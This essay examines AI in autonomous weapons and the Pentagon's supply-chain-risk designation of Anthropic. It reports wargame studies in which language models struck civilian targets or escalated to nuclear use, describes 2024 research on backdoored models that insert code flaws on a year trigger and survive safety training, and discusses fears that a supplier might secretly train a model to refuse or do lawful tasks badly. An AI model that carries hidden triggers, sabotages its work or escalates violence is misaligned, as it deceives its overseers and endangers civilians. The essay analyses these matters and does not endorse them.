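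A machine without fear or anger also has no pity, which weakens this reply. Soldiers have refused to fire on prisoners and protesters, and an officer who wants a massacre has to find people willing to carry it out. Software would carry out the massacre for anyone who controlled its settings. Arkin wanted to build refusals into the robot, but the army that owns it could remove them.

### How an accurate system can be wrong half the time

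A hypothetical system screens 10,000 vehicles and buildings in a district, 100 of which are lawful targets. It finds 95% of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any such system.

- Correct designations: 95% of 100 = 95
- Wrong designations: 1% of 9,900 = 99
- Share of designations that are wrong: 99 / (95 + 99) = 51%

The system classifies 9,896 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its seller could truthfully call it 99% accurate. Half of its designations are still wrong, because objects it must not hit outnumber lawful targets 99 to 1. With the same software, the share of wrong designations changes a lot with the share of lawful targets.

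| Lawful targets among 10,000 objects | Correct designations | Wrong designations | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 91% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 9% |

The commander who decides where to send the system therefore affects its error rate as much as the engineers do. At a known military depot, most objects are lawful targets. A weapon sent to find a class of vehicle anywhere in a province, which makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, will mostly encounter things it must not attack. A wrong designation doesn't always mean a dead civilian, since the object may be a wreck or an empty shed. Better software would also help a great deal. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% instead of 1%, it would produce about 10 wrong designations alongside the 95 correct ones.

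If people review the system's designations before any strike, they have to check 194 designations instead of 10,000 objects, so an error rate that would be far too high in an autonomous weapon is acceptable in an assistant. If the reviewers reject 90% of the wrong designations and 5% of the correct ones, about 90 correct and 10 wrong strikes remain. If they reject only 20% of the wrong designations and approve everything else, 95 correct and 79 wrong strikes remain.

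How much human review helps depends largely on the time spent on each check. At ten minutes each, the 194 checks take about 32 hours, or a working day for four analysts. At 20 seconds each they take a little over an hour, which will tempt a commander in a hurry. Extra time doesn't help much if the reviewer has only the image that fooled the software. Review also can't recover the five lawful targets that the system missed, which may go on to kill the commander's own soldiers.

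### How language models behave in simulated wars

The public has no such error rates for a frontier model in a real war, but researchers have run simulations. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on what a commander should do in 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Experts in military law wrote the checklists for scoring the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92% of the points where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop managed between 31% and 38.5%, and compressing them to save memory cut this to between 7.5% and 14.5%. A drone that had lost its radio link would have to rely on a model of roughly this size.

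In the same test, when the researchers replaced 40% of the intelligence with contradictory reports, Claude's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 40% without replacing it lowered the score only to 0.74. The large models tended to pick one report and ignore the others, so an enemy who knew this would plant false reports.

The three language models that did the scoring were among the nine tested. On a sample of 27 situations, individual AI judges agreed with human experts 89% of the time on average. Gaps of three or four points between the leading models may therefore be only scoring error, but the gap between large and small models is far too big for that.

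*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated air conflicts run with older models. In each, one model played all six imaginary countries, choosing from 30 actions over 14 turns. Llama 3.1 struck at least one purely civilian target in two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. The actions included strikes on a hospital, a refugee camp and a residential city as well as military options. No staff officer would draw up such a list, so these rates can't predict what would happen in a real headquarters. They do show that the choice of model matters, because all three models had the same options.

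Other researchers have tested models in simulated nuclear crises, which are further from anything the Pentagon has asked for. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides made a public statement of intent and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. GPT-5.2 did so in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

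All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and only once because a model chose it. The other two resulted from a rule that imitated accidents by randomly replacing some choices with more extreme ones. Other rules also pushed the totals up. For example, territory moved each turn towards whichever side had escalated further, so escalating was good strategy. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

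A much larger test gave less alarming results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. The models had no opponent and could always choose "no escalation", which probably explains most of the difference from Payne's games.

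However, when the researchers asked each question five times, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. An officer who asked a question only once could not tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of the prompt could change a model's advice. In a one-move board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a pointless nuclear strike in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Telling it to think only in English raised the English figure to 93%. Touchent wrote the prompt to be amoral and to reward winning, and five of the nine models launched nearly every time in any language. The experiment is therefore a poor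 guide to what a model would advise a president, though it is good evidence that small changes in wording can have large effects.

All of these researchers tested public models, not versions adapted for the military, and none gave human officers the same problems. Arkin's argument depends on how models compare with human officers. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 wargame in which Max Lamparth and others compared models with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive.

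Frontier models aren't especially good at flying, which is a different skill from judgment. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (NAVER Cloud's Drone AI Team, 2026) reports a non-military test of ten models in which a tiny model trained on drone data beat the frontier models at flying real drones. General models without that training did better when they commanded several drones, each with its own software agent, than when they steered all the drones themselves. If armies find the same, a frontier model is more likely to direct weapons from a data centre than to fly a drone itself.

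### Who answers for the dead

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow raised an objection to autonomous weapons that doesn't depend on their error rates. He imagined an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft identifies them correctly and bombs them for a bad reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asked who should be tried when the AI makes the decision.

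1. A war is just only if someone can fairly answer for the people killed in it.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for a machine that learns and decides for itself.
3. The commander can't either, because the order didn't determine what the machine did.
4. The machine can't, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. So it is wrong to send such machines to war.

Sparrow based the first premise on respect for the enemy. If nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, he wrote, "we treat our enemy like vermin", and their families have no one to ask why they died. He allowed for accidents in which nobody is to blame, but he condemned weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, and he suggested that landmines are wrong partly for this reason.

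In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Robillard rejects the idea that a machine can be independent enough to excuse its makers but not independent enough to take the blame. He argues that either the machine carries out decisions that people built into it, and those people are responsible, or it is an agent and is responsible itself. He thinks the first is true, and he concluded that there are "no killer robots, just us" in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017).

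Others accept Sparrow's first premise and try to fill the responsibility gap. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points to existing legal doctrines on people who direct others to do wrong.

These proposals work best for recklessness. A general who releases a weapon whose behaviour no one can predict does wrong at that moment, and a court could find so. But war crimes usually require intent, and the general didn't intend to kill prisoners. A conviction for recklessness might not satisfy the families of people the machine killed deliberately, if a machine can be said to act deliberately. Still, Robillard's reply seems right about existing systems. A language model is unpredictable, but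 so is artillery fired into fog, and people still hold the gunner responsible.

Sparrow accepted that having a human approve each strike closes the responsibility gap for now. When he asked the manager of a US Army robot programme about this, the manager quickly insisted that humans would approve any decision to fire. Sparrow doubted that this would last, because armies want such machines for fast-moving battles, where waiting for human approval is a handicap.

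Better technology doesn't clearly remove this objection. A machine that never killed unlawfully would leave no unlawful deaths to answer for, but Sparrow wanted someone to answer for lawful deaths too. And if progress made machines more independent, the gap in responsibility he described would grow.

### Dignity and the decision to kill

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that a human must make the decision to take a life. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, took a similar view in a 2013 report. Both start from the idea that a person's life is so valuable that someone must weigh it before ending it. In their view, a machine can sort people into categories but can't understand what it is to die or to kill, so it treats its victims as objects even if it never picks the wrong target.

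The obvious reply to the dignity argument is that war already kills people without anyone weighing their lives. An artillery crew shelling a map reference doesn't consider the life of anyone standing there, and a landmine can't. A civilian who could choose between a soldier who wrongly kills one bystander in 20 and a machine that wrongly kills one in 100 would surely choose the machine. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the artillery crew's commander at least considered the attack, and that mines are a poor model to follow.

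Sparrow later developed this side of the question in his 2016 article "Robots and Respect", the subject of Ethics & International Affairs' *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* (2016). He conceded that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than critics had acknowledged, but thought that killing people this way still fails to show them the respect that even enemies owe each other.

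Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a related objection, that nobody can write moral reasoning down as rules and that a machine can't act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects this objection too. The first claim seems weaker for language models, which learn from examples, than it did for robots that followed written rules. The second still applies to language models, but people don't usually condemn a soldier who hits a lawful target for the wrong reasons, such as money or boredom.

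The dignity objection concerns people, so it gives no reason to ban a gun that shoots down missiles. Sending drones to hunt individual soldiers is the hard case, because there the objection seems strong, though perhaps not strong enough to outweigh many civilian lives if the drones really did save them.

### Cheaper wars

Governments find it easier to start a war if few of their own soldiers will die in it. Sparrow named this, along with lower cost, as a reason armies first wanted uncrewed aircraft. Critics conclude that autonomous weapons will lead to more wars, including bad ones, and that better technology would make this worse.

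But the argument also counts against body armour, cruise missiles and good field hospitals, all of which reduce deaths among the soldiers of the side that has them. Commanders have a duty not to risk their soldiers' lives needlessly. Governments should also fight some wars that they avoid for fear of casualties, for example to stop a massacre. The argument is therefore about how a country decides to go to war, and a parliament that wants fewer wars can refuse to authorise them.

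Earlier remote weapons kept pilots out of danger but still needed them. If autonomous software replaces pilots, a government can fight a larger war without recruiting more people or persuading those it has to obey. It could do the same against its own citizens. This seems a better reason for concern than casualties, and it would apply even to weapons that never missed.

### Speed, and enemies who don't wait

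Two arguments for autonomous weapons rest on necessity. The first is that some attacks arrive too fast for people to respond. A crew that has to approve each shot at a salvo of missiles could be killed before it finishes. This argument is convincing for defence against missiles and drones, where the targets are objects and the danger is obvious, and it is why the Pentagon exempts many such weapons from senior review. It is much less convincing for weapons that search for people to attack, because an attacker can usually choose when to strike and take longer to decide.

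The second argument is that enemies will build these weapons whatever the United States does. If one army's drones choose targets in a second and the other's wait a minute for approval, the slower army loses, along with whatever moral standards it was trying to defend. This is a serious argument for research and for having the weapons in reserve. It is a weak argument for deploying weapons that don't work, since a drone that hits the wrong vehicle half the time wastes half its warheads. The other side can also make the same argument, so both may end up with weapons that neither would have wanted if the other had held back.

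### What Anthropic objects to

Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons rests mainly on the argument from mistakes. In his statement of February 2026, Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, his emails to Emil Michael during the negotiations made the same point. Anthropic's offer to help improve the weapons suggests that it doesn't think it inherently wrong for machines to kill.

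Amodei's second reason was that without proper oversight these weapons couldn't exercise the judgment that trained troops show every day, and that they needed guardrails "which don't exist today". This could be an extension of the first argument, since judgment partly means getting things right. His January essay on the risks of AI, which the court also quotes, called for "bright red lines" within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". That concern is about who controls the weapons, so making them more accurate wouldn't remove it.

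His objection to mass surveillance is entirely of this second kind. Better models make surveillance more dangerous, so the ban on it can last. The ban on weapons is provisional because, as the models improve, the company will have to say how reliable they must be, and Amodei's statement gives no error rate or test. The Pentagon could then produce results showing that a new model makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do and ask Anthropic to keep its word by lifting the ban. Anthropic could reasonably answer that a model may pass a test and still fail against an enemy who plants false reports. But that would be an argument about evidence, and Anthropic would have to accept that the evidence might go against it.

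Anthropic could instead decide that machines shouldn't kill people at all, or that no government should have an army without soldiers. It would then need to defend that position openly, and the position would be harder to present as a manufacturer's advice about its product.

### Toolmaker or arms manufacturer

A company that makes hammers isn't responsible for a murder committed with one, because hammers have many ordinary uses and the company doesn't know the murderer. An arms manufacturer knows what its product is for and usually which government is buying it. People disagree about whether the arms trade is honourable, but a missile company can foresee that its missiles will kill people.

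The public version of a frontier model is more like a hammer than a weapon. Claude Gov, which Anthropic adapted for security agencies, comes closer to a weapon, though analysts still used it mostly to read and write. A company's responsibility should depend on how much it knows about a particular use and how much it has done to make that use possible. A firm that trains a model to pick targets for drones is making part of a weapon, even if the same model also drafts emails. By this standard, OpenAI could be closer to an arms manufacturer than Anthropic was, because its cleared engineers are there to help units use the models. But a company that sees more of how its models are used can also prevent more harm, so it has less excuse if it fails to.

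Anthropic's strongest claim, which Amodei also made to Michael, is that it knows things about its product that the buyer doesn't. But the Pentagon knows more about weapons, terrain and rules of engagement, and Anthropic admits that it never tested Claude for this work. A maker with special knowledge should at least tell the buyer what can go wrong.

It is less clear whether the maker should also refuse to sell. Sparrow thought that a manufacturer who had warned the buyer that a weapon might attack the wrong targets was no longer responsible when it did, because whoever sent it into battle anyway had accepted the risk. On that view, Anthropic could have given its warning, dropped the ban and left the decision to the Pentagon.

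A warning is enough when the buyer bears the risk, as when a mountaineer buys a rope marked as unsafe. But civilians in a war zone would bear much of the risk from an unreliable weapon, and they haven't agreed to it. A gunmaker that knew its rifles often hit bystanders couldn't excuse itself by putting a warning in the manual. So if Anthropic was right about the model's faults, it had good reason to refuse and not just to warn. That reason would no longer apply if the faults were fixed.

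### Complicity, and the supplier next in line

Complicity means sharing the blame for a wrong that someone else commits. A supplier's share depends largely on whether it knew about the wrong, how much its help mattered and whether it wanted the result. Anthropic's ban fits these criteria poorly because it concerns whether a human approves the strike. In the example of 10,000 objects, a hurried reviewer lets through 79 of the 99 wrong designations, so a company that allows this use but forbids the fully autonomous one prevents only 20 wrong strikes.

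The difference still matters for Sparrow's argument, because the reviewer can be held responsible for the result. But Anthropic based its own case on reliability, so it should care how many of the designations are still wrong after review. Its two bans did not require that reviewers have enough time or a second source of evidence, and it allowed Claude to be used in intelligence and planning. In its defense, Anthropic could not see any of this work, and the Pentagon would have resisted such conditions at least as strongly as it resisted the ban.

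The most common objection to any refusal is that someone else will do the work, probably with fewer scruples. Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, someone more enthusiastic will take it. If only results count, George should accept. Williams thought it also matters that George himself would be doing work he opposes.

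In Anthropic's case the facts only partly support the objection. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the break, and others followed. But the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, so the refusal did cause it some difficulty. The replacements also may not all have been less careful, since OpenAI kept control of its safety filters. If every supplier thinks refusing is pointless, none will refuse, even if all would rather not do the work.

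Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon switch suppliers makes sense if he aimed only to limit what Anthropic sells. It would be odd if he believed that the next supplier was about to help build something monstrous. He wrote that Anthropic would not "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk", which is a promise about Anthropic's own products and leaves the Pentagon free to buy the same thing elsewhere.

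## Whether a company's restriction is a security risk

Amodei presented Anthropic's refusal as a decision about what his company would sell. Hegseth treated it as a danger to military systems, and on 3 March 2026 he signed findings under two laws that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. American supply chain rules had mostly been aimed at foreign companies that a hostile government might control, such as the Chinese telecoms maker Huawei. Anthropic was an American company that had stated its conditions openly. A federal judge in California decided that Hegseth could not use one of the laws against such a company, but an appeals court in Washington decided that he could use the other.

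### Why a refusal worries a commander

Officers planning an operation need to know how their equipment will behave. They can carry a spare radio in case one breaks, but a language model poses a different problem because its maker may have trained it to refuse some tasks. The buyer can't inspect the model to find out everything it will refuse, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret.

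Michael's memorandum of 2 March, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, relies on this point. He called the model a "black box controlled by a hostile party". A supplier with no views on targeting has no reason to build any into its product, but Anthropic had strong views, had defended them through months of negotiation, and had apparently asked a contractor about a raid. If it came to believe that a lawful use was wrong, it could train the next model to refuse that use, or to do it badly, without telling anyone.

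According to Michael, the danger grew in stages. It began with a "potentially manageable" business negotiation, then increased when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when the company asked for what he called an approval role in operations. He said Anthropic then took the dispute to the press and, during active operations, questioned how the military was using Claude. By the end he considered the company an "unacceptable national security threat".

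This argument doesn't require sabotage to be likely. Armies routinely guard against unlikely failures that could sink a ship or kill its crew, and a lawsuit for breach of contract can't protect people whose software has refused to assign interceptors to incoming missiles. The appeals judges in Washington found this persuasive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes their conclusion that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

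Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on suspecting sabotage. Joel Thayer is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and filed a brief on the government's side. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected that a supplier of mission-critical AI had kept control over lawful military uses, which leaves commanders uncertain even if the supplier means well. The problem might even be worse if the company is sincere, since a company acting on conscience is less likely to give way in an emergency.

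### What the evidence supports

The government's account of the danger changed as the evidence came in. On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a deployed copy, and in his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that live access was not the department's "true concern". They said the department feared that Anthropic would secretly change a model in advance to reflect the company's moral and policy judgments.

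This fear has some basis. In 2024 Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues trained experimental models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and testers who didn't know the trigger could have missed it.

Ordinary testing also has limits. If a model refuses none of 3,000 varied requests, the testers can be about 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar ones. A headquarters that sends 500 requests a day could still get a refusal about every two days, and the estimate holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones. Testing is also better at finding accidental faults than deliberately hidden ones.

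But the Pentagon decides when a new model goes into service, which the government did not dispute. If the Pentagon distrusted the next Claude, it could keep the one it had already tested, which cannot change, or stop using Claude altogether. Michael said that the department was auditing its Anthropic software for intrusions, but the government never claimed that the audit had found any. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. A rival could hide a trigger in its model just as easily, so the case against Anthropic in particular rested on the company's motive.

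Officials did not always act as if they believed in that motive. Hegseth said nothing about unsafe or compromised models when he met Amodei in February. On 17 April, six weeks after the designation, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, the company's cybersecurity model. According to a note from the law firm Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Justice Department lawyers told the California court that the designation it was considering would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military national security system. The Department of War might forbid this separately. If the government had expected Anthropic to plant hidden flaws, it would surely have begun by banning code written by Claude.

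Anthropic's last reply was that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. The government's best answer was that Claude had reached the military through contractors such as Palantir, so refusing to sign with Anthropic would not have removed it. This is a real difficulty, since writing a ban into each contractor's terms would probably have been slow. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

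The evidence gives the Pentagon a good reason to prefer a supplier without conditions, but much weaker support for the claim that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. How much this difference matters legally depends on which law the government uses.

### The two statutes

Congress passed the law now at 10 U.S.C. 3252 in 2010 because it worried that counterfeit parts and malicious code could enter military systems through a global supply chain. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

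Under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), a supply chain risk can come from "any person", not only an adversary. It is the risk that such a person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation in order to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate how it works.

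| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Secretary of War and the heads of the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last act in the list | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| What the agency may exclude | Suppliers of national security systems and of technology bought for them | Suppliers of almost any information technology, including cloud services |
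| Advance notice to the supplier | Not in the statute | Notice and a chance to reply, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Both laws let an agency refuse a supplier's products and make its contractors do the same in their work for the agency. Before excluding a supplier, the agency's head must find in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available.

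Neither law allowed the broadest part of Hegseth's post of 27 February, which barred everyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government conceded in court that this order had no statutory basis. A defence contractor may therefore use Claude in its other business, but not in work for the Pentagon while the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

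### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the final judgment. It suspended the President's order to all agencies, Hegseth's post and the designation under the 2010 law. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency order suspending the injunction. On 27 August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.

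She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that the First Amendment protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking about it.

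Judge Lin rejected this for several reasons. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for about two years without any official calling them a security risk. The threat of designation came only after the dispute was in the newspapers, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. In his memorandum, Michael gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. The government had also told the court that it feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights, which suggested that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

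At the hearing she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

The passages about the press are the strongest evidence of retaliation, but they aren't conclusive, because a customer may reasonably lose confidence in a supplier that argues with it publicly during a negotiation. Still, losing confidence better explains a decision to change suppliers than an order to every federal agency, including those with no military work.

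Judge Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the government takes away something protected. The designation harmed the company's reputation and removed its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic saw the reasons only after it sued, so it had no chance to correct Michael's mistaken belief that it could interfere with a deployed model. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court held that the Pentagon should first have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

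She read the 2010 law as covering covert acts by an enemy, not an American company openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that officials had skipped required steps. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the required discussion of milder options. Under Pentagon rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. He dated it the first working day after Hegseth announced the outcome.

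Judge Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that the President lacked the power to order agencies to stop using its products. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory and lacked due process. Her ruling leaves each agency free to end or decline a contract with Anthropic for a lawful reason.

### The ruling in Washington

Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit heard the challenge to the designation under the 2018 law. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation during the case, but they agreed to decide the case quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes their comparison of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI in wartime.

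At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the supply chain risk designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026). By then it had seen the company's evidence about deployed models, so its decision was no longer based on ignorance of how Claude worked.

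On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1, with Katsas writing the opinion, Rao joining him and Henderson dissenting. The case depended largely on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" must mean something hostile because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". The majority used a neutral dictionary meaning: to arrange, operate or control skilfully. In this sense, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works because it deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes Katsas's summary that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case.

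Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He also considered manipulation in this sense a certainty, not merely a risk, because Anthropic said openly that it trained Claude this way.

The statute's wording gives him some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, and a person can extract data from a system without malice. But readers usually interpret the last item in a list in light of the ones before it. People who see a sign forbidding "knives, guns or other dangerous items" would not normally give up their car keys, although keys can hurt people. Every software company arranges and controls how its product works, so on the majority's reading the definition covers them all. That leaves only the other requirements, that exclusion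 be necessary and that milder measures be unavailable, to separate dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones.

The majority applied those requirements leniently. The National Law Review reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude. Anthropic had argued that an ordinary termination would have been less damaging than labeling it a threat. The majority answered that a termination for the same stated security reasons would have carried the same stigma, and that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. Judge Lin had given little weight to similar evidence because Anthropic's later growth came while her injunction was protecting it.

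The majority relied on Claude's past refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and on the uncertainty after the Maduro raid about whether the contract had allowed Claude's use there. It treated Anthropic as "willing and able" to enforce contractual limits through training. This can be reconciled with the finding in California that the limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual if the majority was thinking about what Anthropic could train into a future model, which was also the government's remaining argument.

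Henderson agreed with Anthropic about the list of verbs. She thought Congress meant to cover deceptive acts by people who want to subvert government systems, and that the law's history confirmed this. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces lawful limits in good faith must either agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

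### Where the rulings conflict

The two rulings are compatible in how they interpret the statutes. The 2010 law requires an adversary, and Katsas accepted that Judge Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive. The 2018 law covers any person, so it can apply to a company that openly refuses some uses even when the 2010 law does not.

The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both determinations on the same day in the same dispute, but Judge Lin concluded that he was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that he acted because the company had refused a contract term.

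The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the Pentagon's willingness to keep negotiating after the dispute became public. On 4 March, Michael wrote in an email that a deal was "very close", which suggested to Judge Lin that the security fear was not genuine. The majority thought the Pentagon's continued interest in a deal after Anthropic's public advocacy was evidence against retaliation. But the Pentagon could have wanted a contract on its own terms while also resenting the publicity, so this is weaker evidence than either court thought.

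They also disagreed about notice. The majority held that prompt notice after the designation, with a chance to contest it, was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. It considered the skipped steps harmless because, in its view, they would not have changed Hegseth's mind. The Pentagon's refusal to reconsider in June makes that plausible. But a rule that excuses skipped steps when the official's mind is already made up offers little protection to the people who most need it. In the Hesai case, the same court had refused to presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference.

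Both rulings can apply at once because each court reviewed a different designation, and in practice the government needed only one to exclude Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the exclusion as in force despite the California judgment. That judgment still protects Anthropic from the wider measures, including the President's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from every military supplier.

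### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or en banc, with all the court's active judges. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued that the majority had extended a law about hostile foreign actors to nearly every government contractor, and that Hegseth had bypassed the law's notice requirements. The company also argued that the ruling contradicted the court's own due process decisions and ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

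The supporters who filed briefs a week later included former CIA director and defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials, and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, thinks that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had shown in its own words which threats it had in mind.

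The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Appeals courts seldom rehear cases en banc, and usually do so only to resolve conflicts between their decisions or questions of exceptional importance. The majority's definition of "manipulate" seems broad enough, because it will govern every later case under the 2018 law. Its findings about why Hegseth acted are more specific to Anthropic. The court had announced no decision by early December. If it agrees to a full rehearing, it would normally set aside the September judgment while it considers the case.

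In the spring, both sides in the California case asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review, writing after the September decision, reported no further action in the Ninth Circuit. That appeal concerns the March injunction, which the permanent one has since replaced, so the government would need to appeal the final judgment to undo Judge Lin's findings. If it does, the Ninth Circuit could reach its own view on whether Hegseth retaliated. If the two appeals courts disagreed on that question, the Supreme Court would be more likely to take the case.

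### What other suppliers risk

The D.C. Circuit hears all challenges to designations under the 2018 law, so its reading applies to suppliers nationwide. A company in California cannot ask Judge Lin to strike one down. Any agency head can use the law. Under the current reading, a health department could in principle exclude a supplier whose model refuses to answer certain medical questions, if it makes the same written findings.

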